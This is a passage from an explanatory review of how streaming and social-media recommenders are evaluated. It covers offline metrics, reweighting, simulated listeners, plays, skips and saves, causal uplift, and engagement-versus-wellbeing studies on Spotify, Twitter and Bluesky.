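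Some gains on past data were probably never real. Ludewig and colleagues compared twelve algorithms, including six recent neural networks, under the same conditions. In most cases a simple method beat all the networks. The strongest simple methods were usually nearest-neighbour ones, which find past sessions similar to the current one and recommend other items from them. Most of the papers that introduced the networks had left such methods out of their comparisons, and some researchers had used the test data to decide how long to train their models.

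### Do listeners prefer the more accurate system?

Offline scores for playlists usually rest on the assumption that the track a playlist's maker chose next also suits other listeners. Kamehkhosh and Jannach (2017), in *User Perception of Next-Track Music Recommendations*, tested this with 277 people, most of them university students in Germany and Brazil. Each participant heard 30-second excerpts of four tracks from a playlist, followed by four possible next tracks, and rated how well each possible next track fitted. One was the maker's choice. The others came from a nearest-neighbour method, a version of it that also matched features such as genre or tempo, and a method that picked the greatest hits of the artists in the playlist and of similar artists.

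The participants saw no titles or artists, and hiding these can change which playlists do best. In an earlier comparison that Kamehkhosh and Jannach cite, Apple's Genius playlists were far ahead when listeners saw no names, but a method based on similar artists did slightly better when the names were visible.

The researchers converted the ratings into points, with three for first place and none for last. The greatest hits received 649 points, the maker's choice 645, the feature-matching method 594 and the plain nearest-neighbour method 520. These ratings agreed fairly well with accuracy in earlier offline tests, where feature matching had improved on plain nearest neighbours and greatest hits had been hard to beat.

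But in almost half of the trials, participants already knew the greatest-hits track or its artist. In the trials where the best-rated track and its artist were both new to the participant, the greatest hits fell from first place to last with 403 points, and the feature-matching method led with 631. An offline score that favours popular songs may therefore agree with listeners' ratings partly because popular songs are familiar and listeners prefer familiar songs.

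Matching songs to a playlist's features didn't always help. One playlist kept a steady tempo of about 125 beats per minute, and 68 percent of participants recognised tempo as its main theme. They still preferred two songs at about 75 beats per minute to the one the program had matched for tempo.

For *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station*, Ludewig and Jannach (2019) built an online radio station and assigned 50 people to each of five recommendation methods. Each person chose a starting track and heard excerpts of at least 15 more. They could like or skip tracks, and these reactions changed what came next. Participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

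Two of the methods, nearest neighbours and greatest hits, resemble ones in the earlier study. The others were Spotify's own recommendations, a neural network and a simple co-occurrence rule, which picks the tracks that most often appear alongside the last one. The researchers also ran the usual offline test on playlists that Spotify users had made. In the table, precision is the share of the first five recommendations that appear later in the playlist, and the hit rate is the share of cases in which the next track is among those five. The questionnaire averages come from Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues' fuller account of the same study.

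| Method | Precision | Hit rate | Likes per person | "I liked the station" | "I would use this system again" | "I discovered unknown tracks that I liked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 27.1% | 13.7% | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.20 | 4.06 |
| Greatest hits | 17.2% | 5.2% | 5.38 | 5.80 | 6.00 | 3.94 |
| Spotify | 0.9% | 0.2% | 4.48 | 5.37 | 6.04 | 5.22 |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 15.1% | 5.36 | 5.22 | 5.39 | 4.04 |
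| Co-occurrence | 23.4% | 13.5% | 6.48 | 4.78 | 5.25 | 4.29 |

The method with the best precision also had the best-liked station, but otherwise the offline scores agreed poorly with listeners' ratings. The co-occurrence rule came second on precision and last in listeners' ratings. Spotify's recommendations scored close to zero offline, yet people were about as willing to use them again as the leading method's. Across the five methods, listeners' liking for the station had a rank correlation of 0.3 with precision and −0.1 with the hit rate, though five methods are too few for either number to be reliable.

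Spotify's result has at least two possible explanations. The researchers had trained the other four methods on playlists from the same dataset as the test, which gave those methods an advantage offline. Spotify's recommendations were also clearly the best for discovery, which Ludewig and Jannach suggest made up for weaknesses elsewhere. Discovery counts for little when a test measures how well a system reproduces an existing playlist.

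The co-occurrence rule received the most likes but the lowest ratings. It played very popular songs, and likes rose closely with popularity (a correlation of 0.89). It also played many songs that people hated, which a count of likes leaves out. The most common rating for its tracks was 1 out of 7, while for every other method it was 7.

The participants were paid crowdworkers who listened for about five and a half minutes in total, long enough to notice a bad match but far too short to tire of a playlist. It is also much easier for participants to say they would use a system again than to do so.

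### Reweighting the log

A service can't run a questionnaire for every model it trains, so researchers have tried to correct the log. The standard method, *inverse propensity weighting*, multiplies each logged reaction by the probability that the new system would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the old system made it.

Suppose a playlist can open with a hit or with a new song, and the old system picked the hit at random 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 listeners, 900 heard the hit and 540 of them finished it. The other 100 heard the new song and 70 finished it. The overall completion rate was 61 percent. To estimate the rate for a system that would open with the new song 80 percent of the time:

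- weight for the hit = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22
- weight for the new song = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8
- estimate = (540 × 0.22 + 70 × 8) / 1,000 = (120 + 560) / 1,000 = 68%

If the true completion rates are 60 and 70 percent, this estimate is correct, because 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68. The service has learned how the new system would perform without playing its playlists to anyone.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisy. Because 70 people contribute 560 of the 680 weighted completions, a few chance reactions among them can change the result a lot. With 1,000 listeners, the standard error is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a live test of the same size. Matching the live test's precision would take about 19 times as many logged listeners. If the old system had played the new song only 1 percent of the time, the weight would be 80 and the standard error about 21 points. If it had never played the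 song, there would be no reactions to reweight.

Engineers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this adds bias. A cap of 4 lowers the estimate above to 40 percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of listeners brings it back to 67 percent, which is close here but won't always be.

The problem becomes severe with whole playlists because the weights multiply. If a new system is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of the 30 tracks in a list, that list has a weight of 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. Weighting each track separately avoids this but brings back the assumption that tracks don't affect one another.

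The KuaiRand experiment shows that large weights can harm a ranker even when the probabilities are exact. Felekis and colleagues trained a ranker with the weights, and its AUC on the target data was 0.708, compared with 0.721 for their own method. The two were practically equal for the first five places, which probably matter more to someone who hears only the top of a list.

Corrected logs can still help decide which playlist algorithms to test on listeners. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) report in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* that, contrary to much earlier work, properly conducted offline experiments with playlists correlate well with A/B results. They conclude that such experiments are highly likely to identify the best candidates for a live test. This kind of evidence seems better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to forecasting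 how much listeners will gain.

### Simulated listeners

Unlike reweighting, a simulator can predict reactions to playlists that nobody has heard, but the quality of its training data limits how accurate those predictions can be. Tomasi and colleagues trained theirs on sessions in which the service had shuffled the songs at random. This removes the old system's ordering from the data, but not its choice of songs.

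The researchers built two versions of a model that predicts how a listener will react to each track. The simpler version treats each track separately, while the other also uses the earlier tracks and the listener's reactions to them. They trained a playlist program against the simpler version, because training against the other was much harder, and then used the other version to score the program.

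A week-long test with 2 million users compared Spotify's existing system with four other ways of making playlists: a random order, a match between simple profiles of the user and the track, a direct ranking by the simple simulator, and the trained program. In the simulator, the random order did worst, the profile match did better, and the other two tied for best. The live results followed the same pattern, with a small gap between the top two that could easily be chance.

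This supports the simulator only weakly, because it rests on four points, one of which is a random shuffle that any reasonable simulator should place last. Teams more often need to choose between two good rankers, and the test was too imprecise for that. Listeners completed 10 percent more tracks per session with the trained program than with the existing system, but the confidence interval ran from 27 percent fewer to 47 percent more. The interval for streams in Felekis and colleagues' test was more than a hundred times narrower, and this test could not have detected a gain like theirs.

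A program that trains against a simulator can also learn to exploit its mistakes. Suppose a simulator is right about 990 of the 1,000 tracks in a pool, and the best of those have a completion rate of 80 percent. It is wrong about ten obscure tracks. It predicts 90 percent for them because only fans appear in the log, when the true figure for other listeners is 30 percent. A program that fills a 30-track playlist takes all ten, plus 20 of the good ones:

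- simulated completion rate = (10 × 90% + 20 × 80%) / 30 ≈ 83%
- real completion rate = (10 × 30% + 20 × 80%) / 30 ≈ 63%

Without the ten tracks, both the simulated and the actual figures would be 80 percent. The simulator is wrong about only 1 percent of the pool, but including those tracks raises the playlist's simulated score by 3 points and lowers its actual score by 17. This is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but here a program searches for the errors far more thoroughly than a person would.

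Scoring the program with a second model, as Tomasi and colleagues did, catches some of these failures. On the public dataset, the second model predicted that listeners would skip every track the trained program chose in some sessions, but it predicted no such sessions for the direct ranking. This check is weaker when both models learn from the same data, because they may make the same errors. It gives no protection if the program is trained against the model that later scores it. Tomasi and colleagues appear to do this when they use the line through their four earlier results to forecast a live improvement for a program trained on the more complex simulator.

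A team could also use a language model to simulate listeners or judge finished playlists. It should be checked in the same way, by testing whether it ranks playlists of similar quality in the order that real listeners do. Telling a good playlist from a random one would be too easy a test. A language model might also favour songs that people write about a lot, much as an offline score favours songs that many people have already chosen.

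Making these simulators more accurate also helps only up to a point, because they learn to predict behaviour rather than enjoyment. Tomasi and colleagues found that some people commonly skip most tracks, while others let nearly everything play. A perfect simulator of the listener in the kitchen would predict that she finishes the stale songs, and a program trained against it would get no extra reward for replacing them.

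## What do plays, skips and saves say about a listener's satisfaction?

Plays, skips and saves are some evidence of enjoyment. The strength of that evidence depends on who was listening and what they wanted from the music, which logs rarely record.

### Streams and completed tracks

Services commonly count a stream once a track has played for 30 seconds. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) use this cut-off for Deezer data and treat anything shorter as a skip. They note that the industry largely uses the same threshold to decide when a play earns money. The threshold works better for accounting than for measuring taste, because a stream shows only that the song didn't put the listener off in the first 30 seconds. Someone who gives up on a four-minute song after 35 seconds produces one stream, as does someone who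 sings along to the end.

Finishing a track is stronger evidence that a listener likes it when she could easily have skipped it. Suppose she likes half of the songs in a playlist. With her phone in her hand, she finishes 90 percent of the songs she likes and 40 percent of the others, so the chance that she likes a song she has finished is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. With her phone in the next room, she finishes every song. Her completion rate is higher, but the chance that she likes a finished song is still 50 percent, so her completions give no information about her taste.

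An article from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, describes many Spotify sessions as hands- and eyes-free. Once people press play, the company knows very little about their experience.

Recommender software often treats each repeat play as further evidence of interest. One well-known formula sets the confidence that a listener likes a track at 1 + α*r*, where *r* is the number of plays and α is a constant, so the thirtieth play adds as much confidence as the second. Sguerra and colleagues question this. Their earlier research found that interest in newly released songs tends to start low, rise as people get to know them, and then decline as they tire of them. A song with only two plays may have failed to appeal or may not have had time to, and fifty plays last autumn may not reflect what the listener wants now.

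Researchers who analysed about 11 million interactions by 40,600 Deezer users propose using skips as well as plays. They estimate the chance that a listener will let a song run past 30 seconds, given how many times the listener has played it before. When that chance is close to one half, behaviour is nearly random and the signal is least reliable. They report that a recommender became more accurate when it took this uncertainty into account.

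### Skips

A skip usually carries more information than a completed track because the listener has to act to skip a song. Pandora, an American internet radio service, also lets listeners give a song a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, trained a model on all three reactions. Its accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points when it learned to rank songs a user had liked above songs that user had rejected or skipped, rather than above random songs. On a Spotify dataset in which skips were the only negative signal, the gain was 5.4 points.

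A skip is a much weaker sign of dislike than a thumbs-down. Mei and colleagues' training data from Pandora contain 13 skips for every four thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down, so a service that treated every skip as a thumbs-down would conclude that people dislike most of what they hear. But a service can't ignore skips either, because about a third of the users had skipped songs but never given a thumbs-up.

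People also skip songs they like. Mei and colleagues mention songs that a station has overplayed and songs that a person likes on one station but rejects on another. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) adds songs that the listener has recently heard elsewhere. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models infer people's interests, gives a similar example from video, in which someone who skips several cooking clips may still be keen on cooking if she responds strongly to other food videos.

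A skip partly reflects the song. A song's skip profile, the rate at which people skip it at each moment, is specific to that song and very stable over time and across regions. Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, traces the profile to a few events within the song and finds that reactions to such events follow a similar time pattern across genres and devices. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) locates many of these moments just after a change of section, such as from verse to chorus. If 40 percent of listeners leave a song when a long spoken passage begins, one more skip at that point reveals little about the person who made it, whereas skipping a song that almost everybody finishes reveals more.

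Unfamiliar music makes skips more frequent too. Hansen (2021), in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, examined two months of streaming by 200,000 people and found that they were more likely to skip tracks that were far from their usual taste. A team can therefore lower its skip rate by playing more familiar music. The rate is especially misleading when someone is looking for new music. Such a listener might go through 20 tracks, skip 17 within seconds and save the other three. Her skip rate is 85 percent, but she may be much happier with the service than the bored kitchen listener, who skipped nothing.

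### Saves and session length

Saving a song takes deliberate effort, so unlike a play, it can't happen while the listener is asleep. But she may save a song either to mark it as a favourite or to remind herself to try it later.

A save is also much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose again that a listener likes half of what she hears, and that she saves 5 percent of the songs she likes and 0.5 percent of the others. A save raises the chance that she likes a song from 50 to 91 percent, while the lack of a save lowers it only to 49 percent. A recommender that learns only from saves therefore has good evidence about the few songs she saves and almost none about the rest.

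Session length is the hardest of these signals to interpret. A session may be long because the listener likes every song, can't find what she wants, finds it hard to stop, or is asleep. In *Spotify*, a write-up of a talk about the company's metrics, Kuldeep (2021) reports that people stream sleep playlists for much longer on average than playlists in general. A short session can be a success, for instance when someone only wants to hear one song before leaving the house.

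### Sleep music and shared accounts

Even a signal that reflects enjoyment can mislead a service about what to recommend. According to Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), the company's systems long treated everything a person streamed as representative of their taste. This failed for people who played music for sleep, exercise, parties or their children, and for people who shared an account. The engineer who wrote the post found that sleep music made up more than 30 percent of their listening. Discover Weekly, a playlist meant to introduce new songs, kept recommending drowsy piano music, although by day the engineer liked upbeat electronic music, funk and West African tracks.

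In February 2023 Spotify introduced a button that excludes a playlist from a listener's taste profile, the company's interpretation of what she likes. Past and future plays from that playlist stop counting towards the profile, but the same songs still count if she plays them elsewhere. By October more than 20 million people had used the button. On average they were playing about 4 percent more music from recommendations than before, and nearly 10 percent more music overall. The button may not have caused all of this increase, because these people chose to use it, perhaps when they were already becoming more interested in their recommendations. Listening also rose in an A/B test before the launch, but the post describing the test doesn't include the size of the increase.

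Spotify later extended the option to single tracks. Both versions rely on the listener to notice the problem and deal with it. They help a household that shares an account only if its members play different things.

Another approach is to infer the situation from the time of day and the device. Hansen found that the tracks in a session were more similar to those in other sessions from the same context than to those from different contexts. A model that adjusted a listener's average taste for the context and her recent sessions predicted her plays more accurately than existing models did. The improvement was largest in the least common contexts, where an average over all her listening is presumably least useful.

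### What the listener came for

Time and device are only rough clues to a listener's purpose, so some researchers have asked listeners directly and compared the answers with listening logs. Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues (2018) combined interviews and a survey with data from a streaming service in *Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery*. They found it easier to estimate satisfaction when they considered listeners' goals, departures from their usual behaviour, and their strongest interactions with individual tracks.

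Each of these corrects for something a simple average hides. Ten skips are a warning sign if the listener hardly ever skips, but normal if she skips half of everything. If a playlist of 30 unfamiliar songs includes one that she then plays every day for a week, the playlist has probably done its job, even if she skipped the other 29.

Mehrotra, Lalmas and colleagues studied intent on a larger scale in *Jointly Leveraging Intent and Interaction Signals to Predict User Satisfaction* (2019), using Spotify's home screen, which offers rows of playlists and other recommendations. They interviewed 12 users in person, then used an in-app survey to ask people returning to the home screen why they were there and how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 5. They sampled 3 million iPhone users in the United States, of whom 4.5 percent responded. The data contain 200,000 judgements by 116,000 people.

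The team identified eight intents from the interviews, the survey and a statistical grouping of the answers. The table shows four of them. It combines the summary in *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) with an account of the same study in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023).

| Why the listener is on the home screen | What the logs showed |
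|---|---|
| To get to saved music quickly | She spends little time interacting. The time she takes to succeed and the time she stays are the best clues to her satisfaction. |
| To put on background music | Those same two measures reveal little about her satisfaction. |
| To find new music to hear now | She tends to play fewer songs, for less time. |
| To explore an artist more deeply | She tends to play songs for longer. Saves and downloads are more important clues. |

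Lalmas and Mehrotra explain that scrolling, too, can suggest dissatisfaction when someone wants music at once and satisfaction when she is browsing.

The team then tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. A single model for all sessions did little better than chance, even with the listener's intent as an input. Training a separate model for each intent worked much better, which suggests that intent changes how much weight each signal should get, rather than only making some groups happier than others. The best model gave each intent its own effects but shared information between intents, which helps when an intent has few responses. It improved accuracy by more than 20 percent over the single model. However, the question was about the home screen, so a listener could give it a 5 for getting her to a playlist quickly, even if the playlist then bored her.

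When Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service, with 2,632 usable responses, intent made less difference. In predicting which viewers would give a 4 or 5, the basic model was 81 percent accurate with or without the viewer's intent. It identified every satisfied viewer, but only by labelling practically everyone satisfied. Intent clearly helped only in predicting who would give the lowest score. Part of the reason may be that listeners can sample songs by playing them, whereas viewers choose a film by browsing, watching trailers and reading descriptions, so a play means something different on the two services.

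### A different bar for each playlist

A service can't ask about intent in every session, but the playlist someone chooses is often a clue. Spotify's home screen used a *contextual bandit*, a program that tries out recommendations and learns from a reward which ones suit which situations. The reward was 1 if the user streamed a playlist for at least 30 seconds and 0 otherwise. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) replaced this single threshold with several:

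1. An algorithm sorts users and playlists into groups at the same time, based on how long each user streamed each playlist.
2. Every pairing of a user group with a playlist group then has its own typical range of streaming times.
3. The reward for a session depends on where it falls in that range.

Suppose people in one group usually stream sleep playlists for four hours and chart playlists for 12 minutes. A 20-minute session would then count as a failure for a sleep playlist and a success for a chart playlist, whereas the old rule would have counted both as successes.

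Kuldeep puts the sample at about 800,000 users, 900,000 playlists and 8 million interactions. The researchers tried several ways of turning a range into a reward, including graded scores, and using the plain average as a cut-off worked best. Rewards specific to each pairing raised the expected stream rate by more than 25 percent compared with the 30-second rule. That figure is an estimate from past data, and it measures streaming, so it doesn't show that listeners were more satisfied. This cut-off also treats typical behaviour as the standard of success, so someone who sets a timer and falls asleep happily after 20 minutes would count as a failure.

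### Podcasts people subscribe to and podcasts they play

The signal a service optimises for affects what people hear. The clearest test is in *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), which describes two podcast recommendation models on a platform with millions of users. One was optimised for subscriptions and the other for plays. When both went live, people's listening differed substantially between them. Optimising for plays favoured some types of podcast, disadvantaged others and could undermine users' "aspirational interests".

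A listener might subscribe to a history series and a Spanish course because she wants to be better informed, then play comedy on the way home because she is tired. Her plays record what she chose when tired but not the ambition behind her subscriptions, and neither is clearly her truer preference. She may never take the Spanish course, and recommending it every evening would only annoy her. But a recommender trained only on plays has no data showing that she wanted it.

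As a remedy, the researchers tested *calibration*, which adjusts a list so that its mix of categories reflects the mix of a user's interests. If four in ten of a user's subscriptions are educational, calibration might give educational shows about four of ten places, even if filling all ten with comedies would earn more plays. The researchers conclude that such balanced recommendations can help satisfy diverse interests. Someone still has to choose which record of the user's interests the list should reflect.

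Music has a similar divide. A listener who wants to learn about jazz may save a dozen albums but keep playing her usual songs.

### Would she have played it anyway?

To judge its recommendations, a service also needs to know whether they caused the plays. A fan who checks a band's page every Friday will find its new album without help. If Spotify recommends the album on its home screen and she plays it from there, the log records a success, but the recommendation has changed almost nothing. Researchers call people who would have played the music anyway *always-takers*. A model trained to predict plays ranks recommendations to them highly because their plays are the easiest to predict.

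Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, set out to find them with data from a *holdback*, a random set of recommendations that Spotify was due to show but withheld. For a given listener and item, described by the data *x*, the effect of a recommendation is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *x*]

where *Y*(1) is 1 if she streams the item when the service recommends it and 0 if she doesn't, *Y*(0) is the same for when the service withholds the recommendation, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at one moment. But because the service withholds recommendations at random, it can compare similar people who did and didn't get one.

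The model estimates the probability of a stream if the service shows a recommendation (*p*₁) and if it doesn't (*p*₀). One neural network produces both estimates, with shared layers trained on all the data and a separate output for each. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ doesn't estimate the recommendation's effect, as it normally would, because the two probabilities cover different lengths of time. After showing a recommendation, Spotify counts only streams within a short window, from minutes to hours, so that it can plausibly credit them to the recommendation. After withholding one, it counts streams over two days, because people take longer to find something on their own.

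Suppose a recommender could suggest the new album to either the fan or a listener who likes similar music but has never heard of the band.

| | Fan | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁: streams it soon after a recommendation | 60% | 30% |
| *p*₀: streams it within two days without one | 70% | 2% |
| *p*₁ − *p*₀ | −10 points | +28 points |
| Streams it within two days of a recommendation | 72% | 31% |
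| True effect over two days | +2 points | +29 points |

The recommendation makes the fan slightly more likely to listen, but subtracting the two probabilities suggests the opposite because some of her streams come the next day, after the short window ends. The size of this error varies from person to person, so subtraction can also rank listeners in the wrong order. For example, someone who usually notices a recommendation in the morning and plays it at night could look unaffected.

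In principle, Spotify could count streams over the same two days for both groups, but Vlontzos and colleagues used data that the company already collected. In those data, the two groups' records also start at different points. The holdback records start when a server selects a recommendation, while the other records start when it appears on a screen, and the two counts differ by about 30 percent.

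Their solution is to show a recommendation only if *p*₁ is at least one threshold and *p*₀ is at most another. If *p*₁ must be at least 20 percent and *p*₀ at most 40 percent, the newcomer gets the recommendation and the fan doesn't. A system that ranked them by *p*₁ alone would put the fan first. With 100 such fans, it would record 60 successes, although only about two of the fans would be listening because of the recommendation. With 100 newcomers, it would record 30 successes, nearly all of them caused by the recommendation.

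The rule is cruder than a direct estimate of the effect. It would withhold the album from someone whose chance of listening could rise from 50 to 90 percent, because 50 is above the second threshold.

Vlontzos and colleagues tested the two-threshold rule on Spotify's home screen for two weeks, with millions of users. With the rule, the home screen showed 7.1 percent fewer recommendations than with the same model using only the first threshold. Listening to the recommended content changed by −0.37 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.86 to +0.21, so there was no significant loss, though a small one is possible. The listener satisfaction measures the team monitored didn't change significantly either. If every recommendation had contributed equally to this listening, removing 7 percent of them would have reduced it by about 7 percent, so the removed recommendations evidently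 contributed very little.

The researchers also infer that about 93 percent of the recommendations were already reaching people who wouldn't have found the content otherwise. This doesn't follow, because they had set the thresholds in advance to meet a target for reducing recommendations, and the 7 percent partly reflects that target. Stricter thresholds might have removed more recommendations without any loss.

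A play that wouldn't have happened without the recommendation can still be worth little to the listener. In the kitchen, she is likely to let a stale song play but would almost never look for it herself, so the two-threshold rule would count it as an excellent recommendation.

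## Can people listen more and be worse served?

A listener who lets stale songs play is hearing more music than she wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a service could make this worse while trying to please her. They compare the service to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. A host who goes only by what people eat can't tell whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

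The service in their model wants its users to be happy. Its mistake is to assume that people who stay longer are better off.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The model is about posts and videos, but it also fits songs. The impulsive self reacts to the song that is playing. With probability *p*, the song appeals to that self, and the listener goes on to the next song without considering whether to stop.

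The listener's reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats that self's preferences as her real ones. After each song, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, each song is worth *v* to it on average, and once it loses interest, songs are worth nothing to it. Listening to each song also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its "span".

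A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. If *q* is 0.9, there is a one in ten chance that its interest ends after each song, so this phase lasts ten songs on average. For any *q*, the average is 1/(1 − *q*) songs. Each song in this phase brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*.

The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. With probability 1 − *p* the last song didn't appeal to the impulsive self either, and she stops at once. Otherwise she hears another song and faces the same odds again. On average she hears *p*/(1 − *p*) extra songs, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

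- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The listener's reflective self also decides whether to start a session, knowing how sessions tend to turn out. If the second formula gives a negative number, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and the service gradually finds songs that are harder to turn off but no better.

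| *p* | Songs she wants | Extra songs | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A listener's sessions can grow by half while their value to her falls to nothing. A team that tracks session length would see it keep improving until she suddenly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

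### The same figures from better music

Suppose instead that the service finds better songs. The impulsive self plays no part (*p* = 0), *v* rises from 1.5 to 1.6, and *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.93. Sessions again lengthen from 10 songs to 14, but this time utility rises from 5 to 8.4. In this case, a service that maximises engagement also maximises utility.

The average session length is 14 in both stories, so the team can't use it to work out which one is true. The full distribution of session lengths wouldn't help either. Each phase adds to the length in the same way, so swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution unchanged, even though it can change how much a session is worth to the listener. With *v* = 3, for example, a session is worth 16 if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, but only 1 if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8.

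In practice catchy songs are often good ones too, so a service will seldom change *p* alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also work through the case where *p* and *v* rise together. If *v* = 1.5 + *p* and the other values stay as they were, the listener does best when *p* is about 0.68, where she hears 12 songs and the session is worth 9.7 to her. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.93, when she hears 24 songs and gains nothing. Removing all the moreishness would also leave her worse off, since at *p* = 0 the session is worth only 5.

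Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can differ from the content with the highest utility for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, meaning that it tempts people more to keep listening on impulse, or it holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item. The second reason can apply even to people who never listen on impulse. If the time each song takes would otherwise be worth 1, ten songs worth 1.5 each give a net utility of 5, while twenty songs worth 1.2 each give 4. If nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

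They also suggest ways to find out which case applies. One is to count how many people use the service, as well as how long they stay. In the worked example with *p* = 0.8, a listener whose time is worth 1 per song still gains a little, but one whose time is worth 1.1 would lose 0.4 from the session, so she stays away. Moreish content can therefore drive away people whose time is worth more, while sessions grow longer among those who remain. Another way is to insert a break. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

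The model proves that engagement can rise as benefit falls, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often. The model doesn't include estimates of *p* or *q* for any real service.

### What Twitter's users thought of its ranking

In February 2023, Twitter's default feed ranked tweets by how likely each user was to reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American users whether they wanted the tweets it showed them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

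Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read them in advance. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participant then read all of these tweets in random order and said after each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

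People preferred the ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread). They valued the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the political tweets in the plain feed. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers reported feeling angrier after reading them, though also a little happier.

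Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The ranking also gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but less of it in politics. This is good evidence that time spent can overstate what users gain, though not that the ranked feed left them worse off as a whole.

The audit is limited because it asked about single tweets, whereas people may regret the hour they spent reading them. Its participants were also younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm influenced even the plain feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

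Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisanship, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as before. Twenty tweets are too few to show what a full feed ranked this way would contain, but the result suggests that stated preferences have biases of their own.

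### Living with a different feed

Three experiments published in 2026 changed people's feeds for weeks or months. All three concern social media and politics, so they test the general idea rather than its application to music.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users in the United States to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on subjective well-being. This is only weak evidence of extra use without extra benefit, because life satisfaction depends on so much else that a better or worse feed could easily have no detectable effect on it. The people who switched had also previously opted out of the ranked feed, which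 is X's default, so they may have had unusually little to gain from it.

The largest of the three studies is awkward for critics of engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the 9,386 participants kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest received one of five alternatives. The alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. They also made people's reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being.

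Users reported a marginally better experience with the default rankings. But most of the alternatives aimed to reduce political hostility, and none was designed to satisfy users. The drop in reported experience came mainly from two of the five. One inserted news stories into the feed, and the other replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues suggest that these changes may have pushed out posts that people valued. The rise on X shows that a platform's existing ranking needn't be the one that keeps people longest.

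*Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) describes a test in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme accounts. People with the third feed said they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed did, and Brady says the third feed didn't lose users through boredom. The article, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, doesn't give the size of the difference. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, and a company with years of data might have built a more enjoyable one.

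The result seems to depend heavily on what replaces the engagement ranking. A feed that people enjoy more is possible, but dropping engagement as the target doesn't guarantee one.

### What people want to read and what they wish they wanted

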